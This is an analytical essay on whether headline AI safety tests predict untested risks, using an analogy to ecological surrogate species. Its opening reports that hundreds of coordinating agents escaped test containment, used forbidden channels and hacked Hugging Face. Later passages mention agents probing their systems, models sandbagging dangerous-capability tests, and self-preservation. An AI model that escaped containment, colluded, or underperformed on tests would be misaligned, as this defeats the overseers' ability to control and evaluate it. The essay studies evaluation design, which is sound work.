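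### Whether a cyber score could have predicted coordination

The cyber tests provided a partial warning. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the incident, it noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had already found models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved, increasingly able to sustain long, complex attacks. Breaking into Hugging Face required hacking skill, so a high score on these tests was a good reason to doubt that the test environment would contain the agents.

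California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If that is true, it makes an escape by some agent more foreseeable, but it doesn't follow that anyone could have foreseen hundreds of agents working together. One of the three investigators later published an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

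A test that scores agents one at a time can badly underestimate what a group can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way onto the internet. A developer who tests 100 agents separately will see no escapes about 90% of the time. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ = 0.70.

If the agents can't communicate, about one gets out on average. If the first to succeed posts its method on a message board, all 1,200 may be able to follow. METR found that the real agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group.

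The tasks that mattered most for the incident also had no effect on the scores, because no model had ever solved them. These 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other ((0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47). Evaluators who looked only at the scores would have seen that the agents failed these tasks, but not what they did while failing.

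After the incident, OpenAI built a propensity test that measures how readily a model, during ExploitGym, compromises computer systems it should leave alone. In preliminary results, this propensity could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. The model's ability to hack was presumably the same in both conditions, so a score for that ability could not have revealed the difference in behavior.

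Training probably mattered as well. The model that drove most of the attack was similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training, because OpenAI also described this model as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The models' earlier behaviour offered better warnings. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them and shared information through channels they were not supposed to use. Before the attack, METR had also documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

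OpenAI had programs that monitor models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. A fairer test would use a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had in mind when adjusting the monitors.

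OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all tests in which its more capable models use tools. It is also extending its misalignment tests to models it does not plan to release, adding tests of how agents interact, and auditing models for kinds of misbehaviour its existing tests may miss.

### How many recorded incidents fall under headline scenarios

Two incidents from one company are not enough to estimate how often harm falls outside the headline scenarios, but the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, offers a much larger sample. An automatic classification assigns 988 of its incidents to the subdomains of MIT's risk repository. Of these, 283 involve malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 193 of the 283, and disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns account for another 84. The remaining six involve cyberattacks, weapons or mass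 harm.

The share rises if misalignment and influence campaigns also count as headline scenarios, as they roughly do in the EU code. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* gives totals for a larger set of incidents, and Atherton sorts the database's newest entries by theme.

| Records | Total incidents | Incidents that might fall under a headline scenario | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 988 | 6 (cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm) | 0.6% |
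| The same, adding misalignment and dangerous capabilities | 988 | Up to 14 | Up to 1.4% |
| The same, also adding influence and surveillance | 988 | Up to 98 | Up to 9.9% |
| MIT's tracker | About 1,220 | Up to 97 (cyberattacks, weapons, influence and surveillance) | Up to 8% |
| Entries added from May to July 2026 | 148 | Up to 11 (agents and cybersecurity) | Up to 7% |

The total for MIT's tracker is an estimate based on its published figure of 426 malicious incidents, which make up 35% of the whole. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker has since grown to 1,600 incidents. The newest entries include no group for biological weapons. Several of the 11 incidents involving agents and cybersecurity, such as an agent trying to delete its user's emails, don't match a headline scenario.

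These shares depend heavily on what people report and what editors look for. Fourteen of the 25 influence campaigns among the newest entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton had deliberately searched its local news. Atherton warns against using the groups to measure how often harms occur.

The automatic labels add uncertainty, especially for rare categories. If the classifier mislabelled only 1% of the other 982 incidents as cyberattacks or weapons, it would add about ten false cases to the six. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) found that the best AI models classified incidents about as consistently as human experts, but it compared them on only ten incidents.

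None of these problems seems large enough to reverse the main result. Fraud and manipulation account for about 20% of the 988 incidents, and systems that worked badly account for another 26%. A few headline scenarios are therefore not a representative sample of reported harms. Tests for weapons and cyberattacks leave out most of the ways AI is known to have hurt people, so passing them is not enough to show that a model is safe.

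But if developers aimed to prevent the worst harms, the records can't show that they chose the wrong scenarios. Suppose that AI adds a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills 10 million people. That averages 10,000 deaths a year, yet ten years of records would have a 99% chance of containing no such pandemic. The database also counts every incident once, whatever its size, including two recent scams that used fake pictures of missing dogs.

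The records contain no biological attacks, which could mean that the danger is exaggerated, that safeguards have worked, or that nobody capable has tried yet. The past mix of incidents is also an unreliable guide to the future because it keeps changing. Malicious use made up 57% of the incidents reported for 2025, compared with 35% of the full set, and the share caused by unreliable systems has fallen every year since 2021.

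Incident records are more useful for finding dangers that a list has missed than for deciding what to remove from it. The break-in at Hugging Face did little lasting damage, but it showed that agents could cause serious harm by coordinating, a route that OpenAI's cyber tests did not measure. Developers can learn from such near misses only if they hear about them. Many happen inside companies, yet only 22 of the 988 recorded incidents occurred before a system's release.

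Xinhua reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If all 80 were new to the database and counted as misalignment, they would raise misalignment's headline share of the database's incidents from at most 1.4% to nearly 9%.

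## Where the comparison between species and AI risks holds and where it fails

Incident records can show which dangers a list has missed, but not how much a headline test reveals about an untested risk. Ecologists have tests for how well surrogate species represent other species, but no published study appears to have applied these tests to AI evaluations. Anyone who applies the ecological results to AI is therefore reasoning from two separate literatures.

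Other papers have borrowed related ideas from research on species. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) recommends learning from cognitive scientists, who have long compared intelligence across species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats the search for software flaws as a search for undiscovered species.

### Two ways to match sites and species with AI tests

Sites and species correspond to different things depending on whether a developer wants to predict a risk or to find it.

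| In ecology | If the aim is prediction | If the aim is coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A site | A model | A test scenario |
| The species there | The model's scores for different risks | The kinds of failure the scenario can reveal |
| A good surrogate | A headline score that predicts other scores | Headline failures that lead developers to scenarios which also reveal other failures |

*BioBench* (2025) fits the prediction column, although it measures skill rather than danger. It tested 46 image-recognition models on biological images and compared the results with their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of general photographs. Each model is like a forest, with two scores in place of the plant and beetle counts. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variation in the biology scores. When two of the strongest models were compared, the one that did better on ImageNet did worse at biology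 about 30% of the time.

ExploitGym is an example of coverage. OpenAI chose it to measure hacking, but the transcripts also showed agents coordinating without permission. Similarly, land bought to protect an orchid may also contain a rare frog.

The correlations between groups of species, and between genera and species, are evidence about prediction. Andelman and Fagan's comparison with random species, the surrogacy values, and the comparison of caribou habitat with random land are evidence about coverage. The two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse, but the finding that indicator species explain 13% of the variation in other groups does not suggest that headline tests find 13% of failures.

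In the sage-grouse and panda cases, people had acted on the surrogate species, so these cases count neither among the places where the comparison holds nor among those where it fails. *Two roles for ecological surrogacy*, by Hunter, Westgate and colleagues, calls such species management surrogates, as opposed to indicator surrogates. The two cases bear on whether safeguards built for one AI risk protect against others.

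Each ecological case has a rough counterpart in AI, but the AI evidence is thinner every time.

| Ecological case | AI case | What both concern | What the AI case lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations between groups of species | Twelve models on four safety benchmarks | Whether one measurement predicts another | Hundreds of comparisons to average |
| Reserves planned around popular species | OpenAI's choice of tracked risks | Whether the usual way of choosing is a good one | A comparison with risks picked at random |
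| Caribou range and habitat | Counts of benchmark questions | How much the surrogate covers | A map of what it should cover |
| Mowing for grouse, and panda reserves | The flattering GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face break-in | What happens once people act on the surrogate | A control group |

The comparison also holds less well for coverage than for prediction. A developer who learns of an uncovered failure can write a new scenario for it within days, whereas a planner can't create another old forest. Poor coverage is therefore mainly a problem for failures nobody has thought of yet.

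### What the two fields have in common

People in both fields often choose surrogates for convenience or appeal. The giant panda became a flagship species because people like it, and *Assessing Global Efforts in the Selection of Vertebrates as Umbrella Species* notes that conservationists have also recommended it as an umbrella species. OpenAI tracks only risks it can measure, and uses biological tests to stand in for chemical ones. Choosing this way isn't necessarily harmful. Andelman and Fagan found that popular species did about as well as random ones, so popularity didn't make them worse surrogates, though it wasn't evidence in their favour either.

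In both fields, similar things also predict each other better than dissimilar things do. Plant counts predict counts of plant-eating insects better than they predict counts of soil microbes. A model's defences in biology predict its defences in chemistry better than they predict how severe its answers are.

In AI, however, two risks can seem related only because the same method was used to measure them. Desai and colleagues compared tests of racial and gender bias and found that model rankings on one benchmark's race questions were closer to the rankings on its gender questions than to those on another benchmark's race questions. A developer might conclude that racial bias predicts gender bias, when the agreement may come from the way one research team wrote its questions.

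In both fields, how good a surrogate looks can also depend on the test. Caribou look like a good umbrella species by one measure and a poor one by another. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found a similar disagreement when testing whether four AI benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use measure anything beyond general ability. Zhu fixed the hypotheses in advance. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of tests that vary together, found no separate factor for the four benchmarks. But several factors drawn from the other benchmarks predicted scores on these four better than a single average did, explaining 81% of the variation instead of 77%. That advantage disappeared when Zhu used another family of statistical methods.

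### No complete list of AI risks

An ecologist can check how well a surrogate species represents the birds in a region by using a list of those birds. Nobody has such a list of AI risks, so it seems impossible to test whether headline scenarios represent the rest.

Ecologists don't have a complete list either. Böhme cites an estimate of 8.7 million species on Earth, of which biologists have discovered only 14%. Researchers test surrogates on the groups they can count and assume that the others behave similarly. AI researchers can do the same by treating a known risk as if it were unknown. They also have an advantage over ecologists, who can't go back and survey a forest that loggers have cleared. When someone discovers a new kind of failure, AI researchers can test older models for it, if the developers have kept them, and check whether the old headline scores would have predicted it.

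The assumption that unknown risks behave like known ones may still be wrong. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that safety cases based on evaluations depend on a stronger assumption, which they call comprehensive threat modeling, that evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm. If the evaluators have missed one, the model can pass every test and still be dangerous.

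Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers might be able to justify this assumption for misuse. Evaluators would need to find only the methods that malicious people could find, and they can have advantages over those people, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. The assumption is much harder to justify for an AI system that acts on its own, because the system may notice methods that no human has considered. Their paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), gives the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might spot biological threats that people miss.

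They propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify such assumptions, with review by outside experts, and halt development if the justification is inadequate.

If headline scores predicted untested risks well, a developer wouldn't have to list every path to harm. The weak relationships in ecology are a reason to doubt that the scores can do this unless there is direct evidence, which supports Barnett and Thiergart's request for a justification. They don't settle whether development should stop without one. No developer can prove that its list is complete, so a regulator who insisted on near-certainty could forbid every advanced model. Barnett and Thiergart accept that consequence for high-risk systems, but someone who thinks the missing risks are probably small, or that delay would do serious harm, will not.

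Between proving that a list is complete and merely hoping so, there is the option of estimating how much is missing. Böhme shows how to do this for fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to find flaws. Each input corresponds to an individual animal that an ecologist catches, and each kind of behaviour it triggers corresponds to a species. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably more to find. A standard estimate is

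chance that the next input reveals a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of inputs so far.

Suppose a developer runs 2,000 test conversations and sees ten kinds of failure exactly once each. The chance that the next conversation reveals a new kind is about 10/2,000, or 0.5%. Böhme checked such estimates by fuzzing six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found them reasonably accurate, even though the fuzzer favoured inputs similar to those that had already produced something new.

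The method would help AI developers less than it helps software testers. It estimates only what more tests of the same kind would reveal, so 2,000 conversations with single users can't show how many failures would appear among 1,200 cooperating agents. It also counts a failure only if somebody recognizes it. And it doesn't measure severity, so the 0.5% might be bad jokes or something catastrophic.

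### Scenarios chosen because they are severe

Ecologists usually want a surrogate to represent other species, whereas a developer may claim only to have tested the worst cases.

If that is all a developer claims, the ecological results aren't relevant. A reserve meant only to protect pandas doesn't fail because leopards die out there. The results become relevant when the developer also claims that the model is acceptably safe. Severity is then like the large range of an umbrella species, a plausible reason to expect wide protection. Andelman and Fagan found that a trait of this kind gave no detectable advantage.

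A suite's score should still reflect the severity of the risks it tests. If one of ten risks accounts for 90% of the expected deaths, a suite that tests only that risk covers 10% of the risks but 90% of the expected deaths, and the second figure matters more. Conservationists make a similar adjustment when they measure coverage of threatened species instead of all species. In AI, however, the weights are mostly guesses, because experts have little to calibrate their estimates against for catastrophes that have never happened.

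### Developers respond to tests

The comparison fails when developers know which tests matter, because they can train a model to do well on them, whereas planning to publish a beetle count doesn't change how beetles behave. This training may make the test results a weaker guide to the risks that weren't tested.

People can manipulate a species count. According to Future Earth's *No Substitute for Surrogates?* (2014), when protecting the spotted owl threatened to reduce logging, timber companies proposed breeding owls in captivity instead. That would have produced more owls without saving any forest. Similarly, training a model to refuse virology questions can improve its score without reducing the other risks the score is meant to represent.

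The comparison still holds, but once a developer trains against a test, the sage-grouse and panda cases are a better guide than the correlations between groups of species. The 13% figure comes mostly from places where nobody was trying to raise the indicator's count, and a similar figure for AI tests could fall quickly once developers began to optimize for them. Testing a version of the model without refusal training avoids part of this problem.

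One objection to the comparison has no good answer. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, a model might recognize a test for dangerous capabilities and deliberately do badly. Some animals avoid camera traps, but not to influence what researchers decide. The ecological results are therefore too optimistic a guide for tests of a model's propensities.

### General ability may connect AI risks more tightly

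Nothing connects frogs and orchids as closely as general ability seems to connect a model's skills. In Zhu's data, which cover 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks, the average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79. Squared, that is 62% of the variation, compared with the 13% that indicator species explain in other groups. The average of a model's scores on 11 benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in its score on a held-out economic one. This is as high as the 70% for genera and families, and more impressive in one respect. A count of genera partly counts the target species, whereas Zhu left the target benchmark out of the average. (The average did include the other three economic benchmarks, so similar tests helped with the prediction.)

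For capabilities, then, the ecological average is probably too pessimistic, at least when the models differ widely. About half of the variation in Zhu's main factor is associated with release date, which acts somewhat like climate across a continent, so skills are probably less closely connected among models of the same age. The connection can also be much weaker between particular skills, as results such as *BioBench*'s 34% show.

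The argument from general ability often also relies on models acquiring dangerous skills in a fixed order, so that a model without the easy ones also lacks the hard ones. Ecologists call the equivalent pattern nestedness, in which the species at a poor site are a subset of those at a richer one. Tälle and colleagues list nestedness among the assumptions behind surrogate species that ecological theory does not support. Zhu's correlations don't establish a fixed order for AI either, because two skills can rise together across models even if some models acquire them in the opposite order.

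General ability seems to predict a model's behaviour less well. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between general capability and safe behaviour. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026). Petrova and Burden tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, resistance to manipulation and acceptance of human control. A single component explained 60% of the variation, and the average correlation between two behaviours was 0.54. They suggest that a few well-chosen behaviours might stand in for the rest, and that a general score might even predict untested behaviours. These results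 support the use of indicators better than the data on most groups of species do.

One reason for caution is that a single AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded all the answers, and Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with AI graders tend to agree whatever their subject. This is less worrying because the model's grades matched human ratings well (a correlation of 0.84). A more serious reason, which Petrova and Burden acknowledge, is that the behaviours may vary together because developers apply similar training to all of them. If so, the general score would predict other behaviours that developers already train for, but not those that no developer has considered.

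Self-preservation may be an early example, although the study can't show why. Its correlation with the shared component was −0.11, so one could infer almost nothing about it from the other 36 behaviours.

### Models from the same family

A study of 12 models may provide much less evidence than a study of 12 forests, because several of the models may come from one company and share training data and methods. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that the more similarly two models generate text, the more their failures tend to coincide.

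The loss of evidence can be large. Suppose the 12 models belong to four families of three, and scores within a family have a correlation of 0.8 on both tests. For judging whether the tests are related, the number of independent models is roughly

12 / (1 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 5.3.

To be statistically significant, a correlation would have to reach about 0.57 with 12 independent models and about 0.85 with the equivalent of 5.3.

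Ecologists also work with samples that aren't independent, since neighbouring forests share soil, weather and wandering animals, and they have long corrected for this. AI researchers can use similar corrections. Desai and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling 31 families of models instead of 53 separate models. Zhu reduced the 96 configurations to 89 distinct models and got almost the same result, but this removed only extra configurations of the same model and left in related models from the same company.

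Correcting for a lack of independence between samples gives a more accurate estimate of the uncertainty but doesn't reduce it. An ecologist can reduce it by adding independent sites in another region. Independent cases are harder to find in AI because only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and they hire from one another and use many of the same methods.

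## How an evaluation suite could be chosen and checked

A developer that can afford only a few tests has to choose which risks to test, and should then check whether the results are informative about the risks it left out. Conservation planners have methods for both choosing and checking. AI researchers have begun to use parts of these methods, mostly to save money on testing.

### Choosing tests for what they add

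Complementarity means choosing each new item for what it adds to those already chosen, and it is simple enough to do by hand. For example, a developer might be worried about eight risks and have four tests, all at the same price.

| Test | Risks it covers |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| C | 5, 6, 7 |
| D | 4, 8 |

A developer that can afford two tests and chooses by complementarity starts with A, then picks the test that adds the most new risks. B and D would each add one and C would add three, so the developer picks C, and the pair covers seven risks. The two broadest tests, A and B, would together cover only five, because B repeats three of A's risks. With money for a third test, the developer would add D to A and C and cover all eight. *Habitats as Surrogates of Taxonomic and Functional Fish Assemblages* used this procedure to design networks of marine reserves, starting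 with the richest site and then adding whichever site had the most that was new.

The six possible pairs of tests cover 5.7 risks on average, so the two broadest tests do worse here than two drawn at random. The same can happen with real species. In *The role of rarity as a surrogate of marine fish species representation*, the sites with the most species of bony fish sometimes covered fewer fish species than random sites did, presumably because rich sites often share the same common species. Sites chosen by complementarity covered more than random sites.

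The procedure doesn't always find the best set. A and B tie for broadest, and a developer that started with B would cover six risks instead of seven. But when all the tests cost the same, the procedure always covers at least 63% of what the best set of that size would cover. For a few dozen tests, a computer can find the best set by trying every combination.

So far, every risk has counted equally. If risk 8 is a pandemic, the developer might count it ten times as heavily as each of the others.

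| Pair | Risks covered | Score with equal weights | Score if risk 8 counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1–5 | 5 | 5 |
| A and C | 1–7 | 7 | 7 |
| A and D | 1–4, 8 | 5 | 14 |
| B and C | 1–3, 5–7 | 6 | 6 |
| B and D | 1–5, 8 | 6 | 15 |
| C and D | 4–8 | 5 | 14 |

The best pair is now B and D. D is the narrowest test, but only D covers the pandemic. B pairs better with D than A does, because D already covers risk 4.

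The choice may not depend on the exact weights. In this example, B and D are the best choice whenever risk 8 counts more than twice as much as each other risk. Experts who disagree about whether a pandemic is five or 500 times as bad as the other risks could still agree on which tests to run. A developer can try a range of weights and argue about severity only if the choice changes. It will often have to supply the weights itself, because few benchmarks rate severity. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 safety benchmarks they examined distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 gave a principled reason for the levels.

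The example also assumes that one test is enough to cover a risk. Gekker and colleagues recommend deliberate overlap, because a capable model may fail a test for an irrelevant reason and a weak one may pass by luck. If two independent tests each catch a danger 70% of the time, at least one catches it 91% of the time. With equal weights, A and C are still the best pair. But if risks 1, 2 and 3 each counted five times as much as the others, A and B would be best, because they test the three most serious risks twice. Overlap helps less if both tests make the same mistakes, as two virology tests with the same AI grader might.

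### A formula for choosing scenarios

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, combine several of these ideas in a formula for testing AI agents. They would choose the set of scenarios with the highest value of

α × coverage + β × risk + η × combinations − γ × redundancy,

where the Greek letters are weights. Coverage is how much of the range of possible situations the set includes, and risk gives extra credit for situations with severe consequences. The term for combinations rewards scenarios in which an agent faces several pressures at once, such as a tight budget and a document with hidden instructions. Redundancy is a penalty for scenarios that repeat one another.

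The term for combinations is the most useful addition to ordinary complementarity. A suite could test an agent's response to impossible tasks, its use of shared services and its hacking ability in three separate scenarios. A simple count would show all three as covered, but no scenario would have tested them together, which is how they occurred in the break-in at Hugging Face.

Nobody has yet tested whether the formula chooses good scenarios. Qi and colleagues call it a design principle, "not a fixed optimization recipe", and don't say how to calculate the four terms or set their weights. They wrote their own scenarios by hand, first 24 and then 100, instead of using the formula to select them from a larger pool, so they couldn't compare its choices with random ones or check whether those choices predicted other failures.

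In their main experiment, they studied the failures of one small model and designed two safeguards, which label tool output as untrusted and block high-risk actions. They then applied both to 13 other models. Failures, weighted by severity, fell in all 13, although one model barely improved (from 0.46 to 0.44). This is encouraging evidence that safeguards designed for one model can help others. But all the tests used the same simulated tools, so the results don't show that the safeguards would work in other settings.

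Their published scores also allow a rough check of whether one part of the suite could replace another. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between respecting permissions and behaving well under social pressure is 0.55. Resistance to misleading or hostile inputs correlates with those two properties at only −0.06 and −0.10. A developer that left out the scenarios testing this resistance would therefore have learned almost nothing about it from the other two groups. With only 13 models, all three figures are uncertain.

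### Testing a suite on risks left out of it

A developer can find out how well its suite predicts unknown risks by treating some known risks as unknown. The procedure would have six steps:

1. **Fix the target list.** Before seeing any results, the developer writes down which risks the suite should represent, how it will measure each one, and how accurate the predictions have to be.
2. **Hold out some risks.** It picks these at random and removes whole families of related risks. If it held out attacks hidden in web pages but kept attacks hidden in emails, the check would be too easy.
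3. **Choose the suite using the remaining risks.** It can use complementarity, expert judgement or any other rule that it wants to evaluate.
4. **Measure the held-out risks in the same models.** Different people should do this, with different question formats and graders, so that any agreement doesn't come from a shared method.
5. **Compare the suite with random suites of equal cost.** This shows how much of its success came from the way the developer chose it.
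6. **Repeat the check for each generation of models**, holding out different risks each time.

The first step matters because researchers can easily find patterns that later disappear. Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between R-Judge scores and avoiding blackmail and leaks. With 25 models, the correlation fell to 0.23, below a threshold they had set for stopping.

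*An Empirical Assessment and Comparison of Species-Based and Habitat-Based Surrogates* (Lindenmayer, Barton and colleagues, 2014) suggests one more comparison. The study used 30 years of data from south-eastern Australia to test whether the number of Leadbeater's possums at a site predicted the numbers of other tree-dwelling marsupials. In the earliest surveys, sites with more Leadbeater's possums also had more mountain brushtail possums. But both animals den in large, hollow old trees, and when the researchers also counted those trees, which was cheaper, the count of Leadbeater's possums lost its value as a surrogate.

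A virology score might predict a model's skill at fraud only because more capable models do better at both. In that case, a cheap general benchmark would predict skill at fraud just as well. A developer should therefore check whether its headline tests predict held-out risks better than a general capability score does.

The marsupial study also supports repeating the check. The relationship between hollow trees and marsupials generally stayed positive for 30 years, but its strength varied. AI training methods change much faster than forests do, so a validation from two years ago may be of little use.

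### What researchers have predicted so far

Researchers have come closest to this procedure in capability tests. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest. Two underlying factors explained more than 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. Scores on five benchmarks predicted a model's other scores with a median error of 3.9 points.

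They chose those five benchmarks using the same data, which makes the result look better than it would on new models. But they also ran a fairer test, predicting the scores of 27 models using only data from before each model's release. With five known scores for each new model, the median error was 4.8 points.

This is strong evidence that a few capability tests can stand in for many. It is weaker evidence about danger, because most of the scores come from tests of mathematics, coding, tool use and knowledge. Half of the errors are larger than the median, so if the danger level on some test is 50 and the predicted score is 46, the developer still needs to run the test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that being predictable doesn't make a benchmark unnecessary, since running it can show where a model fails.

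*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) applies a similar method to benchmarks for agents. It hides half of the scores for each combination of a model and its supporting software, predicts them, and treats a benchmark as redundant if the others predict it well. One benchmark's scores typically predicted another's to within 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. Developers could use this method to choose complementary tests based on actual results instead of topic labels, by keeping the tests that the others can't predict. They would first need to run each test twice to check that its scores are consistent, because random scores are also impossible to predict.

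Other researchers have looked for small sets of questions that reproduce the results of a larger safety test. In *MemRiskBench*, Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026) wrote 120 scenarios about the ways an agent's memory can cause harm, such as revealing one user's information to another, and used a step-by-step procedure to select 24 of them. Five small models ranked in almost exactly the same order on the selected scenarios as on the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.975. The average correlation for random sets of 24 was 0.73.

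The comparison with random sets is useful, but Jiang and colleagues used the same five models to choose the scenarios and to judge them. Picking the scenarios on which the models differed most produced an equally accurate ranking. When they left one model out of the selection, 20 of the 24 chosen scenarios concerned a single risk, conflicting memories. Choosing scenarios for how well they separate models can therefore neglect most of the risks that the suite should cover.

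They also didn't hold out any risk. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) covers many more models, up to 82 on one benchmark, but it too compares each small set of questions only with the benchmark it came from. These methods can make a suite smaller, but they don't show whether its results are informative about other risks.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) is the nearest thing to a held-out test for models' behaviour. It compared models' scores on seven existing safety benchmarks with the harmful behaviour that emerged when researchers trained the models further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving a goal. Most of the benchmarks did not predict this behaviour.

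The best predictor was a test of sycophancy, but how well it predicted harmful behaviour depended on the training task. On one task, its correlation with later harmful behaviour was −0.87, meaning that less sycophantic models turned out much safer. On another task, which the researchers considered very similar, the correlation was +0.31 and not statistically significant. A developer that had validated the test only on the first task would have trusted it too much.

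Some evidence supports a more optimistic view. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) found that a few factors captured much of the variation across a diverse set of alignment tests. It shuffled the models' scores 10,000 times to see how much structure chance alone would produce. Petrova and Burden also found that many behaviours vary together, but *PropensityBench* found that models' weaknesses were specific to each field. Holding out risks would fairly test these conflicting views, because it would show whether the shared factors predict behaviour that wasn't used to find them.

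### Who validates suites now

No developer, government institute or standards body appears to have published a check of its dangerous-capability suite against held-out risks. Such a check would test whether the suite's results predict risks it doesn't cover, which some of these organizations already assume. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how developers choose benchmarks that correlate strongly with broader capabilities, which ideally lets them draw conclusions about high-risk fields "without testing exhaustively in those areas". The Forum recognizes that a model may improve in one dangerous field while its general scores stay about the same, and suggests that experts look for such cases.

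Gekker and colleagues ask, for a single kind of risk, how a developer could verify that a model which fails every task in a suite would also fail at similar tasks outside it. They don't answer the question, and they leave experimental validation of their own guidelines to future work.

Other work checks the quality of the scenarios. For *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026), Choong, Greene and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Carnegie Mellon University asked experts in financial services how their firms use AI. They used an AI model to expand the answers into 107 scenarios in three stages, with people reviewing its drafts at each stage, and wrote a rubric for judging the results. This should make the scenarios more realistic. But testing a model on a realistic scenario about drafting a credit memo may still give no evidence of how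 it handles a suspicious payment.

### Counting the kinds of failure a suite finds

If the developer wants to use a suite to find failures, it can calculate a surrogacy value instead of a correlation. The calculation requires a large pool of scenarios and at least one model to run them on. Reviewers read the transcripts and record every kind of failure, including kinds the scenario wasn't designed to reveal.

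The calculation is the same as for species. *Evaluating β Diversity as a Surrogate for Species Representation at Fine Scale* used 1,000 random selections of sites for its baseline. For a developer with a pool of 60 scenarios, the results might look like this:

| Six scenarios chosen by | Kinds of failure found among held-out risks |
|---|---|
| Random choice (average of 1,000 suites) | 12 |
| The developer's usual method | 14 |
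| Full knowledge of the results | 22 |

The surrogacy value is (14 − 12) / (22 − 12), or 0.2, so the developer's method achieved a fifth of the possible improvement over random choice. If 95% of the random suites found between 8 and 16 kinds of failure, this improvement could easily be luck.

The random suites must cost the same as the developer's suite, so they may contain a different number of scenarios. A laboratory trial with volunteers could cost as much as hundreds of automated tests. If the pool they are drawn from is full of trivial scenarios, random suites will reveal very little and almost any deliberate choice will look good. It would be safer to build the pool from incident reports and a public list such as MIT's repository than to let the team that designed the suite write it.

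This check has a practical advantage over a correlation because the developer can get more data by running more scenarios, without waiting for more models. But a result from one model may not apply to the next, and the three counts will all leave out any kind of failure that no scenario in the pool can reveal.

### How many models a correlation needs

A developer that wants to predict scores needs many models, because a correlation from a small sample is very imprecise. To calculate the margin of error, statisticians convert the correlation *r* to

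*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)).

With *n* independent models, the standard error of *z* is about 1/√(*n* − 3). A correlation of 0.36, about the average between groups of species, gives a *z* of 0.377. With 12 models, the standard error is 1/3, so the 95% interval for *z* is 0.377 ± 1.96 × 0.333, or −0.28 to 1.03, which corresponds to correlations from −0.27 to 0.77. The results would fit a suite that is slightly misleading, is useless, or explains about 60% of the variation in the held-out risk.

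To have an 80% chance of telling a true correlation of 0.36 from zero, at the usual 5% level of significance, the developer would need about

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.377)² + 3 = 58

independent models. Related models count for less. If they came in families of three, as similar as those in the earlier example of 12 models, the developer would need about 132.

The correlation between two safety benchmarks can depend on a single company's models. In Wang and colleagues' data, the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models from eight developers. Leaving out one developer at a time produced values from −0.22 to +0.39.

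Showing that a correlation isn't zero is also a weak test, since a suite with a correlation of 0.36 explains only 13% of the variation. A very good suite is easier to validate than a mediocre one. If 30 independent models gave a correlation of 0.85, the 95% interval would start at about 0.71, so the suite would probably explain at least half the variation. Even with that many models, a weak suite would be hard to distinguish from a useless one. A sample of that size might be feasible if several companies took part.

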